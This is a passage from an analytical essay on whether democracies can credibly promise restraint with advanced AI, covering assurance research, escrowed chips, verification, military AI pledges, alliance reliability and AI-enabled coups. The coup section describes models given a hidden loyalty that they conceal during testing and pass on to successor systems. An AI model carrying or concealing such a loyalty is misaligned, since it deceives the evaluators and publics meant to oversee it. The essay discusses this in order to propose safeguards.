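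Foreigners may also overlook signals that cost money. In Kai Quek's 2016 experiment, participants with more resolve were more willing to pay to signal it, but those who received the signal did not find their threats any more credible. A government that closed an expensive data centre to prove its good intentions could likewise fail to convince other countries.

### Why a promise of restraint differs from a threat

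A threat works only if it comes with a promise. In the economist Thomas Schelling's example, "one more step and I shoot" deters someone only if they believe they won't be shot if they stop. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that researchers have concentrated on the threat and neglected the promise, which they call an assurance. They think doubts about its assurances help explain why the United States, whose threats are easy to believe, so often fails to get its way. In 2002 and 2003, for example, Saddam Hussein had little reason to cooperate with American demands if he expected the United States to overthrow him whatever he did.

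Military power makes threats more believable because a strong country has less to fear from carrying them out. But it makes assurances less believable, because a strong country can easily make further demands.

In March 2018 Cebul and colleagues tested this on 1,028 Americans, using a scenario set in 2025. In it, China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to the Senkaku islands, which Japan administers and China calls the Diaoyu. China's leader promised peaceful relations if the United States agreed and threatened "active measures" if it refused. The researchers varied which country was militarily superior in the region, and whether China had kept a 2020 agreement with Vietnam over other islands or had later pressed for more.

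On a five-point scale, Chinese superiority raised the credibility of the threat by 0.40 points and lowered that of the assurance by 0.18. A record of keeping the deal with Vietnam raised the assurance's credibility by 0.34 points and had no measurable effect on the threat's. It also made respondents about 13% less willing to resist the demand. The record helped about as much when China was stronger as when it was weaker.

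Any country with a commanding lead in AI would resemble the stronger China in this scenario, in that others would readily believe its threats but doubt its promises to ask for nothing more. Good conduct could reduce some of that doubt, but the experiment did not test whether democracy would, because the challenger was always China. Cebul and colleagues leave the effect of regime type to future research. One of their historical examples of successful reassurance is Otto von Bismarck, a German chancellor whom parliament could not dismiss. After defeating Austria and France, he signed a series of treaties to show that Germany wanted no more territory, and for about two decades Russia and France did not ally against it.

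Audience costs may also work differently for assurances than for threats. Leaders who don't carry out a threat do less than they said they would, which can look weak, but leaders who break an assurance do more, which voters may see as strength, especially if they dislike the other country. In 2003 Muammar Gaddafi of Libya gave up his nuclear programme after seeking and receiving assurances that the United States would not try to overthrow him. In 2011 American aircraft helped rebels overthrow him, and the assurances played no noticeable part in the next American presidential election.

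Voters also have to know that their government has broken its word. They can see when a threatened attack doesn't happen, but a government that has promised not to develop an AI weapon can develop one in a classified programme that even most members of Congress don't know about.

An opposition party may not make promises more credible either. Schultz's argument works for threats because the opposition can gain by attacking an unpopular war. If a president promised to limit American AI, the opposition might accuse him of letting China win. Chinese officials would learn from this that the promise had weak support, and they would have good reason to trust it less. An autocrat could make the same promise without anyone at home contradicting him in public.

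### Experiments on broken assurances

A few researchers have asked whether voters punish leaders who promise peace and then fight. Jack Levy and colleagues found in 2015 that Americans disapproved of a president who promised to stay out of a conflict and then entered it. Quek reported a similar result in 2017. But in a study published in 2023, Makito Takei and Philip Paolino repeated the experiment by Levy and colleagues and could not reproduce the result. How much voters punish a broken promise of peace may therefore depend on the time and the circumstances, so foreign governments can hardly rely on that punishment when they make plans.

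Foreigners can also punish a broken promise by refusing to believe the next one. Takei (2025), in *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*, surveyed 1,515 American adults in May 2024 about a future in which either China or Japan announced a massive military build-up. Half of the respondents also learned that the build-up could count as breaking an earlier commitment, either China's to a "peaceful rise" or Japan's to military restraint after the Second World War. The build-up was the same for both halves, so any difference between their answers came from the broken commitment.

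For China, this information cut the share of respondents who would probably believe its future commitments by 18 percentage points. For Japan, the drop was only 5 points and not statistically significant, although a more detailed four-point scale showed a small loss of credibility. The gap between the two countries was significant on both measures. Takei attributes it to China being a rival of the United States and Japan an ally, since people tend to blame an outsider's bad behaviour on character and a friend's on circumstances.

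Regime type could also have contributed, because the rival in this experiment was an autocracy and the ally a democracy. Surveying Chinese respondents about the same two countries would help separate these explanations. If Takei is right, Chinese respondents would judge Japan more harshly.

Takei also asked whether respondents supported the policy change, wanted to work with the government concerned, and trusted that government and its citizens. On these questions, respondents judged China no more harshly than Japan. The broken commitment did not significantly reduce their willingness to cooperate with either country, which suggests that people may still want to work with a country whose word they doubt.

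This kind of penalty doesn't depend on elections, since China and the United States can both lose credibility abroad. Both have a reason to protect it as long as they need other countries to believe them, though a country with a large enough lead in AI might no longer need that. The penalty also varies from country to country. Canada and Japan may excuse a broken American promise about AI that China would remember for decades, so keeping the trust of American allies would do little to help a president reassure China.

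Voters will punish a president for breaking a promise only if they can tell it was broken and wanted it kept. The White House commitment of September 2026 is too vague for voters to recognise a breach. A public pledge that no American company would train a model above a stated size before 2029 would be much easier to check, and journalists and political opponents could hold the president to it. But if most voters would rather have the more powerful model, the president could break the pledge without losing their support. Foreign governments could see this in American opinion polls and would have less reason to believe the pledge.

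## Whether a democracy could promise not to exploit a decisive AI lead

The hardest promise for an AI power to make would be not to use a decisive strategic advantage once it has one. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest ask whether the United States could make rivals such as China believe that promise in advance. They assume that the United States keeps building powerful AI and promises only not to use it to threaten another country's survival, a policy they call restraint.

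### Why a rival might attack first

An AI system far ahead of all others might design new weapons, cripple a rival's networks or manipulate its politics. It is doubtful that this could give a country a decisive advantage, because a nuclear-armed rival could destroy its attacker's cities in return. The attacker would have to be almost certain of stopping nearly every missile, including those on submarines. Patell and Guest cite research suggesting this is unlikely.

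If China feared for its survival, it might accept some risk of nuclear war and launch a preventive attack rather than wait to see whether a democracy would exploit its AI lead. Analysts disagree about how likely that is. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues take the danger very seriously, while Zachary Burdette and colleagues argue that AI probably won't cause the next big war.

In the formal model in the paper's appendix, the rival attacks if the chance of being crushed, multiplied by the harm that would do, is greater than the harm from a war. If, to use invented numbers, a preventive war would do China 30 units of harm and losing its independence would do it 100, China attacks when it puts the risk to its independence above 30%. That risk is the product of three probabilities: that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get it, and that the United States will use it against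 China.

If China puts these three probabilities at 60%, 70% and 90%, the risk is about 38%, and it attacks. If American assurances lower the third to 60%, the risk falls to about 25%, and China doesn't attack. But if China were certain of the first two, the same assurances would leave the risk at 60%, and it would still attack. Patell and Guest therefore think that modest reassurance could work as long as rivals remain unsure what AI can do. The reassurance would need to last only until the rivals caught up or found another way to protect themselves.

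Patell and Guest argue that the United States would benefit most from this because the country would avoid a terrible war, even though some Americans would call it a concession to an adversary. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep the balance stable instead of trying to make them better at winning.

The promise would have to come from the US government, since its armed forces would carry out any attack. Companies are building the AI, but China may not see much difference between them and the government. After a Google DeepMind system mastered the board game Go, Chinese military researchers consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power, according to research that Patell and Guest quote.

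### Why the promise is hard to believe

A government with a decisive advantage could disregard penalties that would hurt it today, which Patell and Guest call the power-shift problem. A trillion-dollar fine would be painful for the United States now, but much less so if AI had multiplied the size of the American economy, and other countries might have no way to collect it. Past good behaviour is also weak evidence of how the United States would use such an advantage, because other countries could still retaliate at the time.

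The type-shift problem is that intentions change. The officials who made the promise may leave office, or stay and grow more ambitious as domination becomes possible. In the invented example, even if China were certain that the present American government was benign, it would attack if it saw more than a 30% chance that this government or the next one would turn aggressive after gaining a decisive advantage.

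Autocracies have both problems too. Democracies change leaders more often because of elections, but their checks on a leader should make one person's growing ambitions less dangerous.

### Five ways to back the promise

Patell and Guest consider four kinds of costly signal and one kind of measure that would make breaking the promise impossible.

| Measure | When the government pays | Example | Would it stop an aggressive government? |
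|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks the promise | A public pledge | Yes, if the penalty is larger than the gain |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Money spent only to show goodwill | No |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | A commitment to years of such spending | No |
| Reducible cost | Now, with a refund for keeping the promise | Chips deposited abroad | Yes, if the deposit is worth more than the gain |
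| Foreclosure guarantee | No penalty needed | Weapons that cannot fire first | Yes, if nobody can get round it |

Suppose breaking a public pledge would carry an audience cost of 20. A government that could gain 10 by crushing a rival would end up 10 worse off, so it would keep its word. If it could gain 100, it would end up 80 better off, so it would break the pledge. A decisive AI lead is dangerous because the gain might be closer to 100.

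A pledge can work without revealing anything about a government's intentions. Both a restrained government and an aggressive one would make it to avoid a war, and the aggressive one would keep it because the penalty for breaking it would outweigh the gain. China could rely on the pledge without knowing which kind of government it faced, as long as it was sure the penalty was large enough.

Democracies may have an advantage here. A decisive lead would free a government from punishment by other countries, but American voters could still remove their president. Domestic penalties might then be the only ones left, and regime type would matter more than it does today. However, voters would have to want to punish a president whose broken promise had made their country supreme. Experiments on broken assurances give little reason to expect that, and Patell and Guest doubt it too. They think there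 would be some damage to a country's reputation, but probably not enough on its own.

Sunk costs fail for a different reason. Suppose a preventive war would cost the United States 30, and it can avert one by spending 15 on a gesture of goodwill. A restrained government pays, because 15 is less than 30. An aggressive government also pays, because it avoids the same war and keeps its chance of gaining 100. China therefore can't tell from the gesture which kind of government it faces. A more expensive gesture doesn't help, since the aggressive government would pay up to 130 and the restrained one only up to 30. Instalment costs have the same flaw, because the government pays them whether or not it keeps its promise.

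A reducible cost avoids this by making the refund depend on good behaviour. A government that could gain 100 by breaking its word would still lose overall if it forfeited a deposit of 120. The penalty is also material, so it doesn't depend on what voters think. But the deposit must be worth more than world domination, even after AI has transformed the economy.

Foreclosure guarantees don't need a penalty. In principle, developers could build AI that was unable to help crush another country, or that always refused to. But users still find ways round refusals, and an AI with no obviously threatening abilities might help invent ordinary technologies that an army could use, or help build a successor without the same limits. Patell and Guest add that a method for permanently locking in an AI's behaviour would itself be dangerous, because it could lock in bad principles as well as good ones and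 make mistakes harder to correct.

### Measures that need democratic institutions

Congress could require its own approval for a first strike, meaning an attack designed to prevent or severely limit retaliation. China's legislature has never shown enough independence to stop its leaders from going to war, so China could not offer the kind of legal check that a democracy could.

American law is currently a weak check on a president's use of force. The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but presidents often order limited attacks without its approval. Under the War Powers Resolution, they must report to Congress within 48 hours and stop within 60 days unless Congress agrees to continue. In 2011, the Obama administration argued that its air campaign in Libya didn't count as "hostilities", so the deadline didn't apply. The first Trump administration argued in 2018 that its strikes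 on Syria were not war in the constitutional sense, and the second Trump administration said it didn't need Congress's approval to bomb Iran's nuclear sites in 2025.

An AI-enabled first strike might be over in hours, long before either deadline. Patell and Guest suggest requiring presidents to consult Congress before using force against another state, but Congress has passed none of the recent war powers reform bills they list. They also warn about definitions. A 2014 bill covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, so it might not have covered a short attack by autonomous systems.

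A rule requiring a public vote before a first strike would reassure other countries much more than one requiring private consultation, because a first strike depends on surprise, which a public debate would destroy. Presidents would fight hard against such a rule for the same reason.

Patell and Guest also propose changes to Special Access Programs. The Pentagon could stop using "waived" status, the most secretive kind, for weapons developed with AI. It could also declare that it would use these weapons only in response to aggression. But rivals still wouldn't see the programmes, and they might conclude from a new rule about AI weapons that such weapons were coming.

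Another option is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how an AI should behave. The government could publish its specifications, change them only through a public process, and restrict access to any model that lacks these safeguards. An official could probably still get round the rules, but only by breaking or changing them, which others might notice.

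Secret rules cannot reassure anyone in this way. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in August the White House decided to show its framework for vetting new models only to selected companies. The framework covers the release of commercial models, not military use, but publishing it would have been much easier than anything Patell and Guest propose.

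### Measures open to any government

Any government can easily make a promise in private talks, so the promise is weak evidence that it will be kept. Regular talks can still help with the type-shift problem, because they give a rival repeated chances to notice that intentions are changing. Governments would also use them to negotiate stronger measures. When the United States and China agreed on their channel for AI incidents in September 2026, they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

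Escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable, is the main example of a reducible cost. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. The United States could wait for a cash deposit to be refunded and then attack, but this arrangement could continue indefinitely. However, the United States might capture the chips as part of its attack, and the host would have to be brave enough to destroy them and act very quickly.

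China could deposit chips in the same way, and its political system might make this easier. Beijing can order Chinese companies to move their equipment, while an American president would probably need a new law or the companies' consent.

Researchers have also proposed tamper-resistant hardware that would enforce agreed rules on the chips themselves, but it may take several years to develop. "Active shields", a more speculative idea, are weapons that could fire only after an enemy attack. Nuclear weapons already have locks that prevent unauthorised launches, but those locks restrain individual soldiers, not the government. An active shield would have to recognise an attack correctly while both sides had reasons to deceive it. A missile that disabled itself on entering another country's airspace would be simpler, because it would need to detect only its own location.

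A government might also agree to an automatic punishment, such as a switch that would cut power to its military data centres if it struck first. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a similar rule, under which UN sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. Patell and Guest think the United States would be very unlikely to accept such limits on its sovereignty today.

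### Whether verification would make regime type matter less

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy their intermediate-range missiles and admit each other's inspectors, so neither had to trust the other's political system. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Anthropic has pointed to such agreements as a loose model for slowing AI development and said that leading laboratories would need a credible way to show that they had slowed down.

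The earlier example of an AI race shows how verification could replace trust in a regime. In that example, a government holds back only if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival is doing the same. Suppose it is 70% sure of a democracy and 40% sure of an autocracy, so it holds back only if its rival is the democracy. Inspectors then visit the rival and find no violations. If they would have caught a violation 90% of the time and never raise false alarms, the government's confidence should rise to 96% for the democracy and 87% for the autocracy, which is enough to hold back with either. If they would have caught a violation only 30% of the time, its confidence should rise to only 77% and 49%, so its decision still depends on the rival's regime type. Inspections must catch more than two-thirds of violations before finding none would make the government confident enough to hold back with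 the autocracy.

Inspectors could approach that standard more easily for some promises than for others. Breaking a limit on the size of training runs would leave physical evidence, because large runs need many chips and a lot of electricity. The promise that Patell and Guest discuss is harder to check, because the United States would keep its powerful AI. Inspectors would have to show that no known system would help crush a rival, and that no unknown system existed. A model's refusals are easy to remove, so one inspection wouldn't be enough to clear the known systems. Ruling out unknown ones might require tracking chips across the whole country. The United States would also worry that inspectors were learning how to build better AI.

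Regime type would affect the inspections too. In a democracy, employees and journalists could alert inspectors to a hidden data centre. But companies in a democracy also have legal rights and political influence that they can use to keep inspectors out. When Congress put the Chemical Weapons Convention into American law in 1998, it allowed the president to refuse inspections on national security grounds. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system for biological weapons, partly to protect commercial secrets. An autocracy can order its companies to admit inspectors, but it can also order them to deceive the inspectors.

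Good verification would make it matter less whether a country is a democracy when it makes promises about what it is building. Verification would help less with promises about how the country will use it, since inspectors can't examine a future president's intentions. Countries such as Kenya would benefit only if the inspecting governments shared their findings.

### What governments have pledged on military AI

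Governments have made several pledges about AI in war, none of which comes close to what Patell and Guest describe.

| Pledge | Who made it | What it asks for | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023 | US Department of Defense | "Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Internal policy |
| Political Declaration on military AI, 2023 | The United States and more than 50 other countries | Lawful use, testing, senior oversight and the ability to switch systems off | Not binding |
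| Statement on nuclear weapons, 2024 | Joe Biden and Xi Jinping | Human control over the decision to use them | No formal agreement |
| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | Donald Trump and Xi Jinping | Human involvement in military decisions that use AI | No known formal agreement |

The American directive allows autonomous weapons but requires senior officials to review some of them before development and again before use. The department can waive these reviews when the military need is urgent. The United States still deserves some credit for publishing a policy that foreigners can read and criticise. The Political Declaration spread similar principles to other countries, but China and Russia did not join.

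By 2022, the United States, Britain and France had publicly promised to keep nuclear weapons under human control, two years before China joined the United States in a similar statement. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* notes that this statement, by Biden and Xi, was not a formal agreement. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) argues that it at least showed major powers could agree on the subject.

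The Shenzhen understanding seems broader, but outsiders know of it mainly from the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". He didn't say what counts as major. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work.

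Within days, the United States had a chance to support binding rules. At a UN conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November, more than 100 countries wanted a new law on autonomous weapons. Seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and New Zealand, led a push to negotiate a treaty within a year. The conference needed the consent of all 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), citing the *Guardian*, attributes the talks' collapse to Russian objections. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) blames both Russia and the United States. Governments settled for a mandate to draft a text that may not create any legal obligations.

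Democracies were among both the strongest supporters and the opponents of a treaty, so regime type is a poor guide to which countries will accept limits. Military power may be a better guide, since the United States and Russia have more to lose from a ban than Austria does. In Shenzhen, Xi called for cooperation on AI safety while Trump opposed global regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), but these positions may also reflect relative power more than regime type. A country that is behind in AI has good reason to want the leading country to slow down, whatever it would do with a lead of its own.

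Even if governments kept all these pledges, a rival would have little protection from a decisive advantage. The pledges concern whether a human makes the decision, so a president could still personally order a first strike with AI-designed weapons.

### Anthropic's training delay as a signal

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on 30 November that Anthropic would wait until January to begin the main training of its next model, which it had planned to start in November. The company would use the delay, of six weeks or more, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees to work such as alignment.

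Amodei called the six-week delay very substantial. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is roughly 12% to 23% of that lead over China. But as Rojas notes, the delay does not affect the models Anthropic already sells.

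In Patell and Guest's terms, the delay is a sunk cost, because Anthropic loses the six weeks whatever it does with the model afterwards. The delay still has some value as a signal to a foreigner who worries about accidents. A careless company would have less reason to give up six weeks for better alignment, although it might do so to impress customers, recruits or regulators. The extra safety work could also reduce the risk of accidents, whatever the company's motives.

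A Chinese official who worries about hostile use learns almost nothing from Anthropic's six-week delay. An American government that planned to dominate China would also want its AI to follow instructions reliably and its weights to be safe from Chinese spies. The delay doesn't bind that government or Anthropic's American competitors, who can use the six weeks to catch up.

Foreigners also cannot easily check that the training has stopped. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) after earlier slowdowns that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who are outside experts with access similar to an employee's. They could confirm a delay if the company let them publish what they saw. Similarly, according to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai discussing a proposed pause, one laboratory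 stopping alone would achieve much less than laboratories in several countries stopping together under effective verification.

Amodei also proposes a law that would set speed limits on AI that improves itself and regulate the pace of frontier development. China could learn more from a public law covering every American developer than from one company's decision, because courts could enforce the law and repealing it would take a vote in Congress. But Amodei writes in the same essay that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", so Chinese officials have no reason to expect that the United States would give up its lead under a law based on his proposals.

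## Whether commitments outlast a change of government or the loss of democracy

If President Trump promised that the United States would never exploit an AI lead, a successor who had not agreed to the promise would inherit it in January 2029. The fourth premise is that a democracy's commitments outlast such changes of government, and that the country stays democratic. AI agreements are too new to test this, so the best evidence comes from military alliances, which governments have made for centuries and have either honored or broken when war came.

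### Democracies as allies

Charles Lipson argued in *Reliable Partners* (2003) that new leaders in a democracy normally accept their predecessors' treaties because power passes from one government to the next by law. He also argued that public debate lets a democracy's partners see whether an agreement has support before they rely on it, and that ratification rules make democracies slow to take on commitments they may not keep. Kurt Taylor Gaubatz found in 1996 that alliances between democracies last longer than other alliances.

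A long alliance may never face a war, so Brett Ashley Leeds's *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003) examines what allies did when war came. Using detailed data on the promises in alliance treaties between 1816 and 1944, it finds that states kept about 75% of them. Alan Ned Sabrosky, who paid less attention to what each treaty required, had earlier put the figure at 27%.

Leeds found that non-democracies were more likely to break their promises, but so were major powers, which she argues lose less by doing so. Her results therefore give other countries more reason to trust Norway than to trust the United States. States were also more likely to break a promise if their power or their way of making policy had changed since they signed. Gaining a commanding lead in AI would change a country's power, and losing the checks on its president would change how a democracy makes policy.

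In statistical tests reported in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies*, Gartzke and Gleditsch (2004) found that democracies were less likely than other states to help an ally at war. They argue that majorities in a democracy shift, and that a new majority may see no benefit in a promise the old one made. Democracies may then need formal treaties because their informal promises are unreliable, which would explain why their formal alliances last so long.

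Part of this disagreement may be about what counts as a broken promise. If a treaty only obliges a state to consult its ally, the state can stay out of the ally's wars and still keep its word. *Careful Commitments*, a study of alliance treaties by Daina Chiba and colleagues, finds that democracies are more likely to sign such limited treaties. States that expect to be bound by their promises choose them more carefully, so a democracy that takes its word seriously might offer China only a vague pledge on AI.

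Another possibility is that something other than democracy explains why democracies seem more reliable. In *Taking Democratic Differences Seriously*, Gibler and Nieman model how states develop together with how they treat their allies, and find that democracies are no more reliable than other states. They also find that alliances formed during conflicts are especially unreliable, which suggests that AI agreements reached during a crisis may be too.

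I think these studies leave the democratic advantage unproven. Leeds's finding is evidence for it, but it comes from a period before nuclear weapons. A foreign government that relied on it would also have to consider her finding about major powers.

### Other treaties

In research on treaties in general, as in research on threats, the category of autocracy is too broad. Chyzh (2014), in *Can you trust a dictator*, divided autocracies into types and found that democracies may not be the only governments with constraints that make them keep their treaties. The only type that seemed to lack these constraints was what she calls bossism, in which one person dominates a ruling party. That description fits China under Xi better than under his predecessors.

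Whether a country keeps its commitments may also depend on its partner's regime. According to *Compliance with International Law in a Dynamic Equilibrium* (Kovac, Dothan and Spruk, 2026), democracies tend to comply with international law in their dealings with each other, but compliance is much less likely when an autocracy is involved. On this account, Canada and Japan would be much more likely to comply with an AI agreement between them than the United States and China would.

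Voters may be part of the reason. Democracy Without Borders' *How the rise of autocracies is reshaping global governance* summarises research in which citizens of democracies, when an agreement ran into trouble, forgave a democratic partner more readily than an autocratic one for the same behaviour. A president who wanted to leave an agreement with China might therefore need only a minor Chinese violation to justify doing so at home.

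Officials' attitudes also matter because officials do much of the work of carrying out a treaty. In *Regime Type and State Compliance in International Cooperation*, Schmid, Tallberg and Koliev designed an experiment with about 2,000 senior officials in ten countries, including both democracies and autocracies. The officials consider invented treaties, and the researchers measure how support for compliance varies with a treaty's subject, the values it expresses, how it is enforced, and how many democracies and autocracies already comply.

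The researchers expect officials in democracies to favour compliance more than officials in autocracies do, especially with treaties on social and political reform. They expect a smaller gap for technical treaties and for those that stress each state's autonomy. A limit on the size of training runs would be fairly technical, so by their theory regime type might make little difference to officials' support for complying with it. In October 2026, the publication list of their parent project, Stockholm University's *Democracy, Autocracy, and International Cooperation (DEMCOOP)*, included no results from the experiment.

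The project began from the observation that several democracies have become less supportive of international organisations while autocracies have increased their commitments to cooperation. This complicates the premise that democracies are more trustworthy. A state can join an organisation without obeying its rules, but a democracy that has left can no longer keep the promises it made as a member.

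### American reversals

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to restrict its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. President Obama did not submit the deal to the Senate, where a treaty needs a two-thirds majority. In March of that year, 47 Republican senators had warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke such an agreement "with the stroke of a pen". President Trump withdrew in May 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying with the deal. By then Iran had shipped most of its enriched uranium abroad.

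The United States has also left the Paris climate agreement twice. Trump's first withdrawal took effect in November 2020, President Biden rejoined three months later, and Trump's second withdrawal took effect in January 2026. Obama had joined the agreement without a Senate vote, and Trump and Biden also acted without one.

A commitment that needed a Senate vote to enter is not necessarily harder to leave. The Senate approved the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences by 88 votes to 2, and President George W. Bush withdrew from it thirty years later without asking Congress. Congress can try to prevent this, as it did in December 2023 when it barred presidents from leaving NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or a new law. No court has yet decided whether that restriction is valid. A similar law would be the obvious way to strengthen an AI agreement, but Congress would have to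 be willing to pass it.

American AI policy has changed even faster than climate policy:

- In October 2023 Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.
- In its last week, the Biden administration published a rule limiting how many advanced AI chips most countries could import, including Kenya and Poland. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to comply.
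- In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chips to China without a licence. In July it said it would grant the licences, and in August it arranged to take 15% of the revenue.

Some of these reversals helped other countries. Poland had complained about the limits on chips and welcomed their removal. But a government that planned its data centres around any of these rules would have had to revise its plans within months, and the H20 decisions were all made under the same president. By August 2026, the administration that had revoked Biden's order had written its own framework for vetting new models.

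### Autocrats who change their minds

Autocrats break long commitments too. Hitler signed a ten-year non-aggression pact with Stalin in August 1939 and invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941. China promised in a 1984 treaty with Britain that Hong Kong would keep its own system and freedoms for 50 years after the 1997 handover. In 2020 it imposed a national security law on the city, which Britain called a breach and China defended as an internal matter. Xi Jinping said at the White House in 2015 that China did not intend to militarise the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, but by 2018 China had reportedly put missiles there.

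The Communist Party was in power throughout the Hong Kong case, so having the same rulers for decades doesn't guarantee the same policy. Even a policy that a ruler has defended for years can disappear quickly. Under Xi, the Party reaffirmed its strict COVID-19 controls at a congress in October 2022 and abandoned most of them that December, after protests and a rise in infections. But since 1964 China has kept its declared policy of never using nuclear weapons first, through several changes of leader and a change of economic system, although no war has tested that policy.

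Elections make American reversals more frequent, but an outsider should care about the total risk over the life of a promise. Suppose a promise needs to last 12 years, and each of three presidential elections has a 25% chance of producing a president who drops it. The promise then has a 42% chance of lasting (0.75³). Suppose also that an autocrat has a 7% chance each year of changing his mind, or of losing power to someone who drops the promise. His promise also has a 42% chance of lasting (0.93¹²). These figures are invented and were chosen to give equal results. Small changes to them could make either country's promise more likely to last.

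A more dependable difference is that democracies give other countries more warning that their policy might change. Other countries know the date of the next American election and can read what the candidates say about existing agreements, as Iran's leaders could in 2016. They have much less warning of a change of mind by Xi, who turned 73 in June and has no publicly named successor. With more warning, a partner can hold back the concessions that would be hardest to reverse. This advantage is smaller if the president changes policy between elections.

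### How a democracy could be lost

A change of government replaces the person who made the promise. The loss of democracy also removes the courts, legislators and journalists who might hold the next leader to it, so the first three premises would all fail at once.

V-Dem still counts the United States as a democracy, but the country's score for legislative checks fell steeply in 2025. That matters because Congress would have to pass and defend any law that bound future presidents to an AI agreement. One year's score doesn't predict the next, but a foreign government that signs an agreement with Washington in 2027 has less reason than it had in 2015 to assume that American institutions will look the same ten years later.

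Advanced AI could make democracy easier to overthrow. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research group in Oxford, makes the same point about democracies that Anthropic makes about autocracies. AI could replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse an order, so a small group could seize power without them. The group could be military officers, company executives or an elected government that wants to stay in power.

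Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could order the armed forces to use AI systems that obey him personally, even when his orders are illegal. A developer could give models a secret loyalty, which the models would hide during testing and pass on to the systems they helped build. Or a few people could have exclusive access to models that are much better than any others at planning, persuasion and hacking, and use them to outmanoeuvre everyone else.

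Proposed safeguards against AI-enabled coups include training AI systems to refuse to help with them, auditing models for hidden loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the strongest models. But somebody has to enforce these measures, and the people in charge may be the ones with the most reason to resist them. The argument for the safeguards is about what capable AI would make possible, so it can't be used to estimate how likely a coup is in any particular country.

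A seizure of power is most dangerous to other countries when it happens in the country that leads in AI. A coup in New Zealand would matter little to Kenya, but a small group that seized power in Washington might gain control of the world's most capable models and of weapons built with them. The same is true of Beijing, except that China has fewer institutions that could resist such a group. Democracy therefore lowers the risk that one person controls such a project today, but other countries remain exposed if democracy fails.

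### A project shared by several democracies

One remedy is to give several governments control of the same project, so that the others can resist if one becomes authoritarian. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues for this, assuming that the first AGI project might in effect become a world government. That could happen if AGI quickly led to superintelligence and no other country caught up in time. Whoever ran the project would decide what its systems should value and whom they should obey.

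Sharing control of a project among democracies can make autocratic control less likely if their risks of becoming autocratic are independent. Suppose five democracies have equal votes, and each has a 10% chance of becoming autocratic. Autocracies would control the project only if at least three of the five became autocratic. If *q* is each country's risk and the risks are independent, the chance of that is 10*q*³(1 − *q*)² + 5*q*⁴(1 − *q*) + *q*⁵, which is about 0.9% here.

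But the risks may not be independent. For example, there might be a 5% chance of a common shock that raises every country's risk to 50%. If the shock came, a majority would turn autocratic half the time. The total risk of an autocratic majority would then be 0.95 × 0.9% + 0.05 × 50%, or about 3.3%, with the shock accounting for three-quarters of it.

| | Five equal partners | One partner with most of the votes |
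|---|---|---|
| Independent risks of 10% | 0.9% | 10% |
| With a 5% chance of a common shock | 3.3% | 12% |

A depression or a war could be such a shock, and so could the project itself. If all five governments relied on the same model and someone had given it a secret loyalty, they could all lose control at once. Sharing a project protects its members best if each also keeps its own way of checking what the project has built.

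The right-hand column is closer to the proposal in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a tentative plan with a draft treaty attached. The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, including non-members that agree to stop training frontier models. The remaining 23% would be for sale to other countries, companies and individuals, but only countries would get votes.

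Most decisions would need only a simple majority, and the United States would have enough votes to make them alone. If it became autocratic, the new regime could do the same. Forethought accepts this because it doubts that the United States would join on less favourable terms.

Major decisions, including what values to give the AI and when to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. The founder requirement is a serious check, since an American autocrat would need the support of five other founders. But the draft treaty leaves it out and requires only two-thirds of the votes. If companies and individuals bought the whole 23%, and only voting shares counted, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%. It could then make major decisions alone, which under the draft include amending the treaty.

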